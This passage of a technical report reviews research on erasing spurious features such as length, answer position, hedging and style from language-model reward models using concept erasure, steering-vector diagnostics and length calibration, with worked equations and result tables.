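Obliviator alternates between two steps. The first trains a small neural network to lower the HSIC between the network's output and the unwanted attribute, while keeping the output dependent on the original representation and, if available, on labels for the wanted task. The second re-expresses the output through nonlinear functions that emphasise the wanted information and have zero covariance with the attribute. Obliviator is designed to make the attribute undetectable even after a further nonlinear transformation, whereas the earlier kernel method only had to prevent a linear classifier from detecting it in one fixed nonlinear space.

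Akbari and colleagues measured leakage as the highest accuracy among three neural network classifiers and seven support vector machines with Gaussian kernels. Obliviator brought leakage close to chance on all three of their datasets. With unmodified BERT representations and no task labels, the best earlier methods left it 8 to 12 percentage points above chance.

How much erasure hurt performance on the task depended heavily on how closely the attribute and the task were linked. In one experiment, the task was to classify tweets as happy or sad, and the attribute was race, inferred from dialect. Akbari and colleagues varied the share of happy tweets written in African-American English and kept the share of sad tweets written in standard American English equal to it. They then erased race until classifiers could predict it only 55% of the time.

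| Share of the matching dialect in each sentiment class | Sentiment accuracy before erasure | Sentiment accuracy after erasure |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75.4% | 74.5% |
| 60% | 75.6% | 69.6% |
| 70% | 74.2% | 62.8% |
| 80% | 72.4% | 57.8% |

With no link between race and sentiment, erasure lowered sentiment accuracy by less than one point. At 80%, sentiment was good evidence of race, so hiding race meant hiding much of the sentiment. A more powerful eraser cannot avoid this entanglement. On the biographies, erasing gender lowered profession accuracy less with DeepSeek's representations than with BERT's. Some of the loss with BERT therefore came from how it encoded the two attributes, not from the link between gender and profession in the data.

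Testing with only one type of classifier can be misleading. After Akbari and colleagues applied a simplified version of Obliviator, neural networks predicted gender no better than chance, while a support vector machine reached about 80%. When they then reduced the number of dimensions, new neural networks did about as well as the support vector machine, so the first networks had failed to learn information that was still there.

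### A guarantee with conditions

Simai and colleagues use a simpler design, a conditional autoencoder. An encoder $e$ turns each activation $x$ into a code $z$, and a decoder $d$ reconstructs the activation from the code and the true label $c$. Training minimises

$$\lVert x - d(z, c) \rVert^2 + \lambda\,\widehat{\mathrm{HSIC}}(z, c),$$

averaging the first term over the examples. Because the decoder receives the label separately, the code does not need to contain it. The penalty pushes the label out of the code, and the reconstruction error keeps everything else in.

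The theory assumes that each activation is $X = f(U, C)$, where $C$ is the concept and $U$ is everything else. Different pairs $(U, C)$ must produce different activations, and $U$ must be independent of $C$. If the decoder then reconstructs every activation exactly and the code is independent of the concept, no classifier of any kind can recover the concept from the code. The code also keeps as much information about the activation as any concept-independent code could:

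$$I(X; Z) = H(X \mid C) = H(U).$$

The four clusters satisfy these assumptions. Let $C = x_1x_2$ and $U = x_1$. The encoder can keep $z = x_1$ and discard $x_2$, and the decoder can return $(z, cz)$. Both signs of $x_1$ are equally common with and without the feature, so $z$ is independent of the feature. This encoder is a linear projection, but the class means can't be used to choose which projection.

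On the biographies, the autoencoder preserved much more information about professions than Obliviator did at similar levels of gender leakage. Always guessing the more common gender is right 53.7% of the time. The Obliviator ranges below cover its versions with and without profession labels. The autoencoder didn't use profession labels.

| Source of representations | Approximate gender accuracy after erasure | Profession accuracy, autoencoder | Profession accuracy, Obliviator |
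|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 56% | 74% | 56–61% |
| GPT-2 | 58% | 70% | 56–65% |
| LLaMA | 63% | 81% | 66–74% |
| DeepSeek | 57% | 76% | 50–70% |

On the tweet datasets, the trained codes still depended slightly on race, so they fell short of the independence that the theorem requires. Simai and colleagues ran 20 statistical tests of independence at each sample size, with a 5% false-alarm rate. With 1,000 examples per test, none detected dependence between code and race. With 5,000 examples, 13 of the 20 tests detected it on one dataset and 10 on the other.

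The assumption that $U$ and $C$ are independent will often fail too. When the same researchers studied toxicity in prompts, topic alone predicted toxicity with 71.4% accuracy, against 50% for chance, so no code could preserve the topic completely and also hide toxicity from every classifier. In a simulation where they gradually increased the dependence between $U$ and $C$, the concept stayed hidden, but the code lost more and more of the part of $U$ linked to it.

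Neither method overturns the conjecture. Akbari and colleagues acknowledge that guaranteeing optimal nonlinear erasure is still an open problem. Simai and colleagues prove what follows once training reaches exact reconstruction and independence, but not that training will reach them. They also assume some structure in how the data arose, although far less than the detailed knowledge mentioned in the conjecture. In practice, however, several kinds of nonlinear classifier now do little better than chance on standard benchmarks after an edit that preserves most of the useful information. These benchmarks concern gender and dialect in text representations, so they provide little evidence about how the same methods would affect a reward model's assessment of quality.

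### Hiding a feature and removing its influence

Making an activation independent of a feature is enough to repair a reward model, because any score computed from that activation is then independent of the feature too. But a score can be independent of a feature that a classifier can still recover from the activation. In the earlier spelling example, the feature was perfectly readable but had no effect on the score.

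Editing a model's activations can change its output as intended while making the original label easier to recover. Simai and colleagues edited activations of Llama-2-7B to switch the gender of the person in a biography. Adding a fixed direction made the model favour words of the new gender in 92.6% of cases. But newly trained classifiers could recover the original gender 99.3% of the time, up from 78.1% before the edit, perhaps because the edit moved the two groups in opposite directions.

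In their kernel experiments, Ravfogel and colleagues also measured how strongly the word vectors associated male and female names with science and art. Erasure lowered the association score from 1.56 to about 0.74. Linear erasure lowered it as much as any kernel did, even though nonlinear classifiers could still predict gender almost perfectly.

For a fixed reward head, the most relevant test is on the scores themselves. A developer can compare matched responses with and without the feature and check the average score gap, how much it varies across prompts, and how often best-of-N selection keeps a response with the feature. If a repair passes these checks, a classifier's ability to detect the feature is no reason to reject it. Hiding the feature more thoroughly matters when someone will later train a new reward head on the edited activations, because the new head can learn to use whatever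 information remains.

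## How to test in advance whether one direction will do

Removing one direction takes little computation, so a developer can try it and see whether it fixes the bias. But a failed attempt does not show what went wrong, and a success on the pairs used to find the direction may not carry over to other prompts. Measuring the activations can help with both problems. Most evidence about which measurements are informative comes from steering chat models, where researchers add a difference-of-means vector instead of removing one.

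### What has predicted successful steering

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, steered Llama-2-7B-Chat towards 36 behaviours. Each behaviour had its own questions, with one answer that showed the behaviour and one that did not. For 250 questions per behaviour, they appended each answer, recorded the activation at layer 13, and averaged the differences between the two activations to get a steering vector. They then added this vector while the model answered 500 new questions. On average, this made the answer that showed the behaviour more likely, but for about a third of the questions it made that answer less likely. That share ranged from 3% to 50% across behaviours.

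Two measurements on the training activations predicted which behaviours would respond. Let $\Delta_i$ be the activation difference for question $i$, and $s$ the average of these differences. The first measurement is directional agreement, the average cosine similarity between the individual differences and $s$:

$$\text{agreement} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\Delta_i \cdot s}{\lVert \Delta_i \rVert\,\lVert s \rVert}.$$

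It is 1 if all the differences point the same way, and close to 0 if most are nearly perpendicular to their average. The second is the discriminability index,

$$d' = \frac{|m_+ - m_-|}{\sqrt{\tfrac12 (v_+ + v_-)}},$$

where $m_+$ and $m_-$ are the two groups' average positions along $s$, and $v_+$ and $v_-$ are their variances along it. If both groups are normally distributed with equal variance, a $d'$ of 1 corresponds to an AUC of about 0.76, and a $d'$ of 2 to about 0.92. Both measurements correlated significantly with larger steering effects and with fewer questions moving the wrong way.

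Agreement was far from perfect even for the most steerable behaviours. Braun's thesis on these experiments, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, compares the length of the individual differences with the length of their average. The individual differences were typically about twice as long as the average for the most steerable behaviours, and more than four times as long for the least steerable. If all the differences for a behaviour were equally long, those ratios would mean an agreement of about 0.5 and below 0.25, respectively.

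Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, put numbers on the relationship for six models and 38 datasets on personas, truthfulness and safety. In place of $d'$ they used a signal-to-noise ratio, which divides the squared distance between the means by the total variance in every direction:

$$\mathrm{SNR} = \frac{\lVert \mu_+ - \mu_- \rVert^2}{\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma_+) + \mathrm{tr}(\Sigma_-)}.$$

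Bhattarai and Alhanai built each vector from half of a dataset and used the other half to measure how quickly the model's preference for the target answer grew with steering strength. Depending on the model, this steerability had a correlation of 0.69 to 0.82 with the signal-to-noise ratio and 0.63 to 0.82 with directional agreement. Some layers and datasets are easier to steer than others, but the pooled correlation with the signal-to-noise ratio was still 0.74 after they adjusted for either. That accounts for a little over half the variance in steerability, so the ratio is useful for screening behaviours but can't reliably show whether a particular one can be steered.

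They also built artificial activations with a known true direction for the feature, and found that the signal-to-noise ratio had a rank correlation of 0.91 with how closely the estimated direction matched the true one. A low ratio may mean that the estimate is poor, in which case more pairs would help, but the simulation had a true direction by construction. For most behaviours in Braun's experiments, about 150 pairs were enough to estimate a direction whose cosine similarity to the 500-pair estimate was above 0.95.

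High agreement can also be an artefact of the prompts. When Braun added instructions or worked examples to the training prompts, the differences agreed more closely, but the resulting vectors steered no better. Every pair contained the same added text, so the differences probably reflected that text as well as the behaviour. The same could happen with the hedging pairs described earlier. Every hedged answer begins with the same phrase, so the differences may agree almost perfectly because of that phrase and reveal little about other ways of expressing doubt.

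### Why raw distance predicted nothing

Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, seem to contradict these findings. They steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours, from talking like a pirate to seeking power, and tested whether behaviours with a larger separation between positive and negative examples were easier to steer. The correlation was −0.045, and separation explained 0.2% of the variance in steering success.

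Their measure of separation was a raw difference, not adjusted for the spread within each group. Suppose one behaviour's groups lie 10 units apart with a standard deviation of 20, and another's lie 2 units apart with a standard deviation of 0.5. The first pair is farther apart, but its $d'$ is 0.5 (AUC about 0.64), compared with 4 (AUC about 0.998) for the second. Bhattarai and Alhanai tested whether this spread matters on their persona datasets by correlating steerability with the numerator and denominator of their ratio separately. The full ratio predicted steerability better in five of the six models.

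Noise also inflates raw distance when there are few examples. With $n$ pairs, the expected squared length of the estimated difference is

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \hat{s} \rVert^2 = \lVert s \rVert^2 + \frac{\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma_\Delta)}{n},$$

where here $s$ is the true mean difference and $\Sigma_\Delta$ is the covariance of the individual differences. Bas and Novak observed that the raw difference shrank as they added examples while steering improved, which fits this formula.

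The lack of scaling is probably not the whole explanation, because Braun's more steerable behaviours also had larger raw differences. Braun multiplied the steering vector by at most 1.5, so a longer vector mostly steered more strongly. Bas and Novak tried multiples from 1 to 20 and had a judge model rate how strongly the responses showed the trait. Those ratings rose and then fell as the text became incoherent, so a longer vector could easily overshoot the peak. It is also unclear exactly what Bas and Novak correlated, because they describe separation as a difference in activations in one place and as a difference in trait scores in another.

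### Whether the output depends on the direction

Agreement and separability describe the activations without showing whether later computation uses them. Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, addresses this with the logit lens, a technique that applies a language model's output layer to an intermediate activation as though it were the final one. The linear accessibility of a concept at layer $\ell$ is the share of prompts for which the correct next token $t_i$ then gets the highest score:

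$$A_{\text{lin}}(\ell) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\Big[\arg\max_v \big(W_U\,\mathrm{LN}(h_\ell^{(i)})\big)_v = t_i\Big].$$

Here $W_U$ is the matrix that turns an activation into one score per token, and LN is the model's final normalisation step. The measure needs no training.

Billa compared 24 concepts, each with two possible answers and with prompts matched in format and number. On five models, a concept's peak linear accessibility across layers had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with the largest change that steering produced in the target token's probability. As a rule of thumb, Billa suggests that steering will do almost nothing if the peak is below 0.05 and will probably work if it is above 0.1.

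Part of the correlation between accessibility and steering effect comes from concepts where both are near zero. Among concepts with accessibility scores above 0.1, the correlation stayed between 0.84 and 0.93 on three models but was only about 0.5 on two others. Across concepts whose prompts and numbers of answers were not matched, it fell to 0.18 and was not statistically significant. The score is therefore useful for comparing similar concepts, but much less useful for comparing, say, a geography question with an arithmetic one.

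Another of Billa's results bears more directly on reward models. A trained logistic regression classifier identified concepts with over 93% accuracy at every layer, including early layers where steering had no effect. Steering worked where adding the direction raised the output score of the target token. It therefore helps to check the direction itself. For the concept of parity, linear accessibility was 0.27, well above the threshold, but steering raised the target's probability by only 0.003. When Billa passed the steering direction through the output layer, the target token "odd" ranked 13,440th.

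A reward model with a linear head has only one output, so the equivalent of the logit lens is a single dot product, $w \cdot p$, between the head's weights $w$ and the unit direction $p$. This dot product is exact at the last layer, whereas the logit lens is an approximation at earlier layers.

Billa calls concepts nonlinearly encoded when a small neural network can recover them but the output layer cannot. The logistic regression result suggests that some of these concepts may instead lie along an ordinary direction to which the output layer gives little weight. Telling the two cases apart requires training a linear classifier on the activations themselves.

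### From adding a direction to removing one

Applying these results to erasure is an inference. Braun and colleagues say they are unsure whether their findings extend to methods that use projection matrices. Steering adds the same vector to every activation, so one strength has to suit all inputs. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) cites several studies in which a fixed strength pushed some inputs too far and others not far enough. Erasure by projection differs because the amount it removes varies with the activation.

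There is still a mathematical reason to expect agreement to matter for a linear reward head. Let $\theta_i$ be the angle between a pair's activation difference $\Delta_i$ and the direction $p$, and let $w_\perp$ be the head's weights without their component along $p$. After the projection, the score gap between the two members of the pair is $w_\perp \cdot \Delta_i$, which satisfies

$$|w_\perp \cdot \Delta_i| \le \lVert w_\perp \rVert\,\lVert \Delta_i \rVert\,\sin\theta_i.$$

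If the cosine is 0.9, up to 44% of the difference's length can still affect the score. If it is 0.5, up to 87% can. A high cosine therefore limits the bias that can remain on individual pairs. A large bias can remain when the cosine is low, but it may not, because the head may give the remaining directions no weight.

Erasure also needs a more accurate estimate of the direction than steering does, so a direction that steers well may be a poor choice for erasure. Braun and colleagues used seven kinds of prompt to build vectors for the same behaviours. The vectors steered about equally well, even though their cosines with one another ranged from 0.07 to 0.86. This is possible because different vectors can push a model towards the same behaviour. But projecting out one vector leaves much of another in place, about half of its length if the cosine between them is 0.86 and nearly all of it if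 the cosine is 0.07.

### A classifier test on five reward models

Fein and colleagues tested their reward models more directly with one round of INLP. They trained a logistic regression classifier on last-layer activations, projected out its direction, and trained a second classifier on the resulting activations. The table gives the AUC for both classifiers. For answer position, which has several classes, it gives the best AUC for distinguishing one position from the rest.

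| Reward model | Length | Position | Hedging | Sycophancy | Style |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.837 → 0.608 | 0.653 → 0.516 | 0.812 → 0.525 | 0.491 → 0.534 | 0.732 → 0.537 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.996 → 0.509 | 0.888 → 0.539 | 1.000 → 0.546 | 0.606 → 0.378 | 0.659 → 0.536 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.999 → 0.587 | 0.642 → 0.516 | 0.869 → 0.524 | 0.613 → 0.489 | 0.669 → 0.621 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 1.000 → 0.655 | 0.935 → 0.524 | 0.931 → 0.561 | 0.771 → 0.455 | 0.723 → 0.535 |
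| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 1.000 → 0.770 | 0.889 → 0.511 | 1.000 → 0.516 | 0.566 → 0.511 | 0.850 → 0.534 |

Fein and colleagues take the table as independent evidence for their division of biases into tractable and resistant. Length, position and hedging are mostly easy to detect at first and much harder to detect after removing one direction. They treat length in Skywork-Qwen-0.6B as a partial exception, encoded along several directions. They attribute the weaker initial detection of sycophancy and style to more complex encoding. The hedging results fit their account well, but the other columns support it less than Fein and colleagues suggest.

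The sycophancy column measures something different from the other columns. Its two classes are regressive and progressive agreement. The response sides with the user in both, so the classifier has to tell whether the user was right. In their sycophancy experiment, Fein and colleagues projected out a direction that separated agreement from disagreement. The table does not test that distinction, so agreement might still be perfectly readable in all five models.

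An AUC near 0.5 in this column means that a linear classifier cannot separate justified from unjustified agreement, as one would expect of an entangled bias. Fein and colleagues similarly infer in the table's caption that both kinds of agreement share a direction. In the text, however, they suggest that sycophancy has redundant or multiple encodings, partly because some AUCs fall below chance after the removal. But a second copy of the feature would give an AUC above 0.5. An AUC of 0.378 means that the classifier usually ranked the examples in the wrong order, more likely because of a pattern in the training examples that did not hold in the test examples.

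Style does not persist after one removal either. Its AUC falls to about 0.54 in four of the five models, and only Skywork-Llama-8B keeps a noticeable remainder, at 0.621. Averaged over the models, the AUC after removal is 0.55 for style and 0.63 for length, so style, the supposedly resistant bias, leaves less behind than length, the tractable one. Style has a lower AUC than length before removal, but position in DeBERTa and Skywork-Llama-8B starts even lower. The style results show a feature that was only weakly separable before projection.

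If some signal remains after one round of INLP, the bias may still lie along a single direction, because removing a classifier's direction can leave the class means apart, as in the earlier two-dimensional example. This may partly explain the 0.770 for length in Skywork-Qwen-0.6B. A cleaner test would remove the difference-of-means direction and then train a new classifier on fresh examples. The table also has no confidence intervals or shuffled-label baseline, so it is hard to judge whether 0.54 differs from chance.

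### Controls that exposed a false direction

Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, show how much such controls can matter. They searched Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B for a direction that predicts whether a chat model will abandon a correct answer when the user objects, using the activation at the last token before the model's second answer. To keep the topic from influencing the direction, they compared conversations in which the model gave in with conversations about the same question in which it held firm, then averaged the differences across questions.

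In a pilot with 52 conversations about 13 questions, a difference-of-means direction appeared to work, with an AUC of 0.814. But it was tested on the same conversations used to compute it. When the conversations about each question were tested with a direction computed only from conversations about the other questions, the AUC fell to 0.53.

Overfitting of this kind is easy when activations have many dimensions. Suppose the activations are pure noise, equally large in each of $d$ dimensions, with $m$ examples in each class. The difference-of-means direction then separates its own data with

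$$d' \approx \sqrt{2d/m}.$$

With 4,096 dimensions and 500 examples per class, $d'$ is about 4, which gives an AUC of 0.998 for a feature that does not exist. Real activations vary mainly along fewer directions, so the effect is smaller but does not disappear. In Aamir and Bin Adil's pilot, the inflated AUC was between 0.7 and 0.8 at every layer. A similar problem affects one result in Braun's thesis, where linear discriminant analysis separated the activations without overlap even for behaviours that were hard to steer. The analysis used 1,000 activations of 4,096 numbers each, and with more dimensions than activations, a linear classifier can separate almost any labelling of its training data.

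Aamir and Bin Adil used three controls in their full study:

- They held out whole questions, because conversations about the same question are nearly duplicates.
- They shuffled the labels within each question 20 times and repeated the analysis, which showed what AUC the method produces from meaningless labels.
- They ran the same analysis on a feature that was certainly present, namely whether the user had objected at all.

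Aamir and Bin Adil also set a pass mark in advance. The AUC had to reach 0.70 and exceed the average for shuffled labels by two standard deviations. At the best layer, it was 0.582 in Qwen, just above the shuffled-label threshold of 0.574, and 0.548 in Llama, below the threshold of 0.581. The control feature gave an AUC of 1.000 in both models, so the method could find a direction when there was one. Because neither model met the pass mark, the researchers did not test the effect of removing the direction.

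The result covers only two small models, one position in the text and a few dozen matched questions per model, and the pass mark of 0.70 is a judgement about what would be useful for steering. The controls transfer easily to reward models, but the shuffled runs should repeat every choice made in the real analysis, including the choice of the best layer. Otherwise the comparison is biased towards the real result.

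### A sequence of tests for a reward model

The steps below combine methods from these papers with the algebra for a linear reward head. No study has validated the full sequence, and most of the steps have no established thresholds. They require only the reward model's scores and last-layer activations.

1. **Build pairs that differ only in the feature.** Several wordings are better than one. Fein and colleagues made their long answers by asking a model to add explanation and context, so their length direction may also reflect thoroughness. Divide the pairs into three parts, keeping all pairs about a question together, and reserve at least one wording for the last part. Use the first part to estimate the direction.

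2. **Measure agreement on new pairs.** Each difference contributes to its own average, so even random differences have a cosine of about $1/\sqrt{n}$ with that average. This is 0.28 for 13 pairs and 0.04 for 500. On new pairs, random differences should give an average of zero.

3. **Measure separability on new pairs.** Compute $d'$ or the AUC along the direction, then repeat the whole procedure after swapping the labels in a random half of the pairs. If the real result is no better than the swapped ones, the direction is not usable.

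4. **Remove the direction and test again.** Project out the difference of means, train one linear and one nonlinear classifier on the second part of the data, and score them on the third. The first part cannot be used for this, because the projection has made its class means equal. If the linear classifier still succeeds, the direction was poorly estimated or differs between kinds of prompt. If only the nonlinear one succeeds, the remaining information is nonlinear.

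5. **Check whether the direction moves the score.** For a linear head, the average score gap is $w \cdot p$ times the distance between the means. Reward scales vary enormously, so this gap should be divided by the standard deviation of scores among responses to the same prompt. On RewardBench2, a benchmark of preferred and rejected responses, Fein and colleagues found an average gap between the two of about 20 points in one Skywork model and 0.005 in DeBERTa. The gaps on individual pairs matter too, since large gaps in opposite directions can average to zero.

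6. **Cross the feature with correctness.** Score all four combinations, before and after the projection, to see whether wanted behaviour survives.

7. **Repeat across datasets.** Estimate the direction on one dataset and measure the remaining score gap on the others. Comparing the directions' cosines is not enough, because what matters is how much of the bias is left. Fein and colleagues estimated a new length direction for open-ended prompts instead of reusing the one from mathematics problems.

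8. **Compare with control directions.** In 4,096 dimensions, a random unit vector typically has a dot product with $w$ of only about 1/64 of $w$'s length, so removing it changes almost nothing and nearly any real direction will look effective beside it. A harder comparison is a direction computed from swapped labels, which tends to lie where the activations vary most. A feature known to affect the score, such as a deliberately inserted insult, can serve as a positive control.

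The sixth step needs the most thought. For hedging, Fein and colleagues compared a correct answer (C), a hedged correct answer (C+U), a hedged incorrect answer (I+U) and an incorrect answer (I). They argue that a reward model capable of the task should satisfy

$$r(\mathrm{C}) \ge r(\mathrm{C{+}U}) \ge r(\mathrm{I{+}U}) \ge r(\mathrm{I}).$$

Hedging should therefore lower the score of a correct answer and raise the score of an incorrect one. The ideal for length is simpler because length should not affect either score.

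The activations give an early estimate of the damage. If $\delta_q$ is the mean difference between correct and incorrect answers, the share of the average reward for correctness that a full projection removes is

$$\frac{(w \cdot p)(p \cdot \delta_q)}{w \cdot \delta_q}.$$

Suppose correctness adds 2 points on average and $w \cdot p$ is 1.5. The projection then removes 15% of the reward for correctness if $p \cdot \delta_q$ is 0.2, and 75% if $p \cdot \delta_q$ is 1.

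This average can be misleading for agreement with the user. Suppose the user is right in exactly half of the test questions. Correct and incorrect answers then each agree with the user half the time, so the direction for agreement can have no overlap with $\delta_q$. The formula gives a loss of zero even if the projection destroys the reward for agreeing with users who are right, because an equal gain on the questions where the user is wrong cancels that loss. The calculation has to be done separately for users who are right and users who are wrong.

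The next table matches patterns of results to the four cases from the start of the report, for an edit just before a linear reward head. A real bias may not fit any single row. For example, a feature may be only partly linear. Each dataset may also have a clear direction that fails on the others, in which case removing several directions may work where removing one does not.

| Kind of bias | Classifiers on new pairs, before removal | Score gaps within pairs | Effect of projecting out the direction |
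|---|---|---|---|
| Removable bias | Linear classifier succeeds | Mostly in the same direction | Gaps shrink sharply on new questions; correct answers keep their lead in every condition |
| Entangled bias | Linear classifier succeeds | Mostly in the same direction | Gaps shrink, but correct answers lose much of their lead in at least one condition |
| Nonlinearly encoded feature | Linear classifier fails; nonlinear classifier succeeds | Average near zero, though individual gaps may be large | Gaps change little |
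| Unused feature | Linear classifier succeeds | Near zero on almost every pair | Classifier fails afterwards; scores barely change |

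## Length and answer position

A preference for longer answers can be justified, because they usually contain more. Kim, Oh and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, therefore define length bias causally, as the effect of length on the score when the content stays the same. Ordinary preference data cannot isolate this effect, because people who write more nearly always add content too. Kim and colleagues create the missing comparisons by adding or removing filler, redundant phrases and repeated sentences, and use a classifier to check that the meaning has not changed.

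Suppose a reward model prefers response A to response B. Kim and colleagues generate K versions of each with the same content but a different length, and compare every version with the other original response. They count the pair as length-biased if more than half of these 2K comparisons reverse the preference. They designed the scheme for reward models that favor long answers. It classes a preference for a shorter, worse answer as implausible rather than length bias, yet several newer reward models have this preference.

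### Erasing length from mathematics answers

Fein and colleagues measured length bias on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. They had a chat model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, attempt each problem 100 times, and kept one correct solution (171 words on average) and one incorrect solution (184 words) per problem. The same model then rewrote the correct solutions with more explanation and context, which raised their average length to 477 words. The length direction is the difference of means between the verbose and concise correct solutions.

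The measure is how often a reward model scores the correct solution above the incorrect one. The concise correct solution is about as long as the incorrect one, so length can hardly affect that comparison. Accuracy should stay the same when a verbose correct solution replaces the concise one. A reward model can meet this standard and still score concise solutions slightly higher, as long as verbosity does not push a correct solution's score below the incorrect one's.

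| Reward model | Concise correct preferred (%), before → after | Verbose correct preferred (%), before → after | Verbose minus concise (points), before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5 → 45.8 | 83.7 → 46.6 | +34.2 → +0.8 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2 → 81.9 | 56.2 → 75.5 | −25.0 → −6.4 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2 → 75.3 | 67.7 → 69.8 | −7.5 → −5.5 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9 → 84.5 | 71.0 → 81.4 | −13.9 → −3.1 |
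| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3 → 78.9 | 67.5 → 75.9 | −11.8 → −3.0 |

Removing the length direction corrected DeBERTa's length bias, even though its accuracy on verbose correct solutions fell from 83.7% to 46.6%. Its 49.5% accuracy on concise solutions shows that it was not distinguishing correct solutions from incorrect ones, so its high accuracy on verbose solutions came from their length. Without the length direction, its accuracy is about equally poor on both.

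The four newer models have the opposite bias. Their developers curated the training data to remove a preference for verbosity, and Fein and colleagues found that such efforts can overcorrect. AllenAI-Llama-8B preferred a wrong solution to a padded correct one 44% of the time. Projection recovered 19 of the 25 points the model had lost to padding. For Skywork-Llama-8B, the gain of 2.1 points was not statistically significant.

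A developer therefore has to measure the sign of the bias before choosing a repair. The common length penalty, which subtracts a fixed amount per word or character, would have made four of these five models worse on this test. Projection removes the average effect whether it is positive or negative, but the developer still needs the sign to judge whether the repair worked, because accuracy on verbose solutions should fall for DeBERTa and rise for the others.

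The remaining gaps are consistent with the algebra for a linear reward head. Removing the direction equalises the average scores of verbose and concise solutions on the pairs used to find it, but equal averages do not guarantee equal accuracy. Suppose correct solutions outscore incorrect ones by 2 points on average, and the differences are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2. The correct solution then scores higher 84% of the time. If padding raises the standard deviation to 3 without changing the average, the correct solution scores higher only 75% of the time.

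### When a higher correlation can be an improvement

Fein and colleagues next took the direction they had estimated from GSM8K's mathematics solutions and applied it to RewardBench2, whose prompts also cover safety and general chat. Removing it eliminated most of the association between score and length in DeBERTa, where the rank correlation fell from 0.611 to 0.067. The correlation rose from 0.369 to 0.441 in AllenAI-Llama-8B, and by between 0.01 and 0.04 in the three Skywork models.

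Fein and colleagues expected these increases, because removing a penalty on long responses should raise their scores. This explanation is plausible, but the correlation alone cannot confirm it. AllenAI-Llama-8B had a positive correlation with length on RewardBench2 even though it penalised padding on GSM8K. Responses in RewardBench2 differ in content as well as length, so the correlation reflects both any length bias and a justified preference for better answers that happen to be longer.

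The projection slightly reduced accuracy on the same benchmark, from an average of 70.1% to 69.3% over the five models. Among the newer models, AllenAI-Llama-8B lost the most, falling from 79.8% to 77.9%. Fein and colleagues judged the repair harmless if accuracy fell by less than five percentage points. This is a lenient standard, since five points separate the top five models on the leaderboard.

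### Why length is only partly spurious

Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, split the quality of a response $z$ to an instruction $x$ into two parts:

$$Q(z \mid x) \propto D(z \mid x) + H(z \mid x).$$

Here $D$ is desirability, which covers length-independent properties such as correctness, consistency and lack of toxicity. $H$ is information mass, the amount of information in the response, estimated with conditional entropy. On this account, length affects judgements mainly because longer responses tend to contain more information.

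They tested the idea by having GPT-4 compare altered versions of its own answers with the originals. Pasting the same answer three times tripled its length without adding information, and the tripled version lost more often than it won. Answers filled with broad, unrelated details also lost, although they had about as much measured information as the originals. Detailed answers beat the originals 65.8% of the time, and concise ones only 16.0%. Human judges similarly preferred the detailed answers 61.6% of the time and the concise ones 10.8%.

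Hu and colleagues also scored the three kinds of answer with ten reward models. All ten ranked the detailed answers first, the originals second and the concise answers last. They present this as evidence of length bias, but their theory also offers an explanation other than bias, and people ranked the answers in the same order. Scores for the tripled answers would have been a better test of length bias.

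Erasing length can therefore remove a useful signal as well as a bias. The risk is small for GSM8K, where extra explanation cannot improve the correctness of a right answer, and larger for open-ended questions, where it may make the answer better.

### Fitting the length curve

The amount of information in a response may also explain why reward does not rise in a straight line with length. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, trained a small neural network to predict a reward model's scores from length alone. The predicted score rose steeply and almost linearly up to about 100 tokens, then flattened, and in some cases fell slightly. Extra words in a very short response often supply a missing part of the answer. Once the response has covered the question, extra words are more likely to repeat what it already says. Zhao and colleagues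 did not test this explanation, and their curve includes any real difference in quality that goes with length.

A bend in this curve does not mean that removing one direction will fail. Let $m(\ell)$ be the average activation of responses with length $\ell$, and suppose that

$$m(\ell) = m_0 + g(\ell)\,p$$

for some fixed vector $m_0$ and direction $p$. Projecting out $p$ then removes the whole average effect of length, whatever the shape of $g$. The reward could rise steeply at first and then level off because $g$ does. One direction is not enough when $m(\ell)$ itself bends through activation space, for instance if very long responses differ from medium ones along a different direction from the one that separates medium from short. Working on activations therefore spares a developer from having to know the form of the curve.

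Other repairs estimate the curve explicitly. Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, assume that each score is the sum of a true reward and a bias that depends only on length:

$$r(x) = r^*(x) + b(\ell(x)).$$

Here $x$ is the prompt and response together. For each length, their method fits a line to the scores of responses with similar lengths, giving more weight to those closest in length. It then repeats the fit with less weight on outliers. The calibrated score is the original score minus the fitted value. The method needs only scores and lengths, not activations, and it calibrated 300,000 responses in 30 seconds on one processor.

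Calibration improved accuracy on RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench2, by an average of 3.11 points across 33 reward models, compared with 2.18 for a fixed length penalty. The mean absolute rank correlation between score and length fell from 0.293 to 0.023. Huang and colleagues also used the calibrated scores to choose training examples for direct preference optimisation, which trains a chat model on pairs of better and worse responses. With Llama-3-8B and one reward model, the average response shrank from 2,404 characters to 1,867.

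Huang and colleagues' method assumes that true quality is unrelated to length, so the expected difference in true reward between two responses is zero whatever their lengths. The results on information mass make this hard to accept for open-ended questions. If longer responses really are better on average, the fitted curve includes some of that quality, and subtracting the curve removes it. Huang and colleagues partly address this with a constant that controls how much of the fitted value to subtract.

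Zhao and colleagues retrain the reward model instead. They first train it normally, so that it acquires the bias, and then fit the small network to its scores. In the last stage they update the reward model and the network in turns, eight steps at a time. The network tries to track the scores, and the reward model minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{BT}} + |\rho(r, \hat r)|,$$

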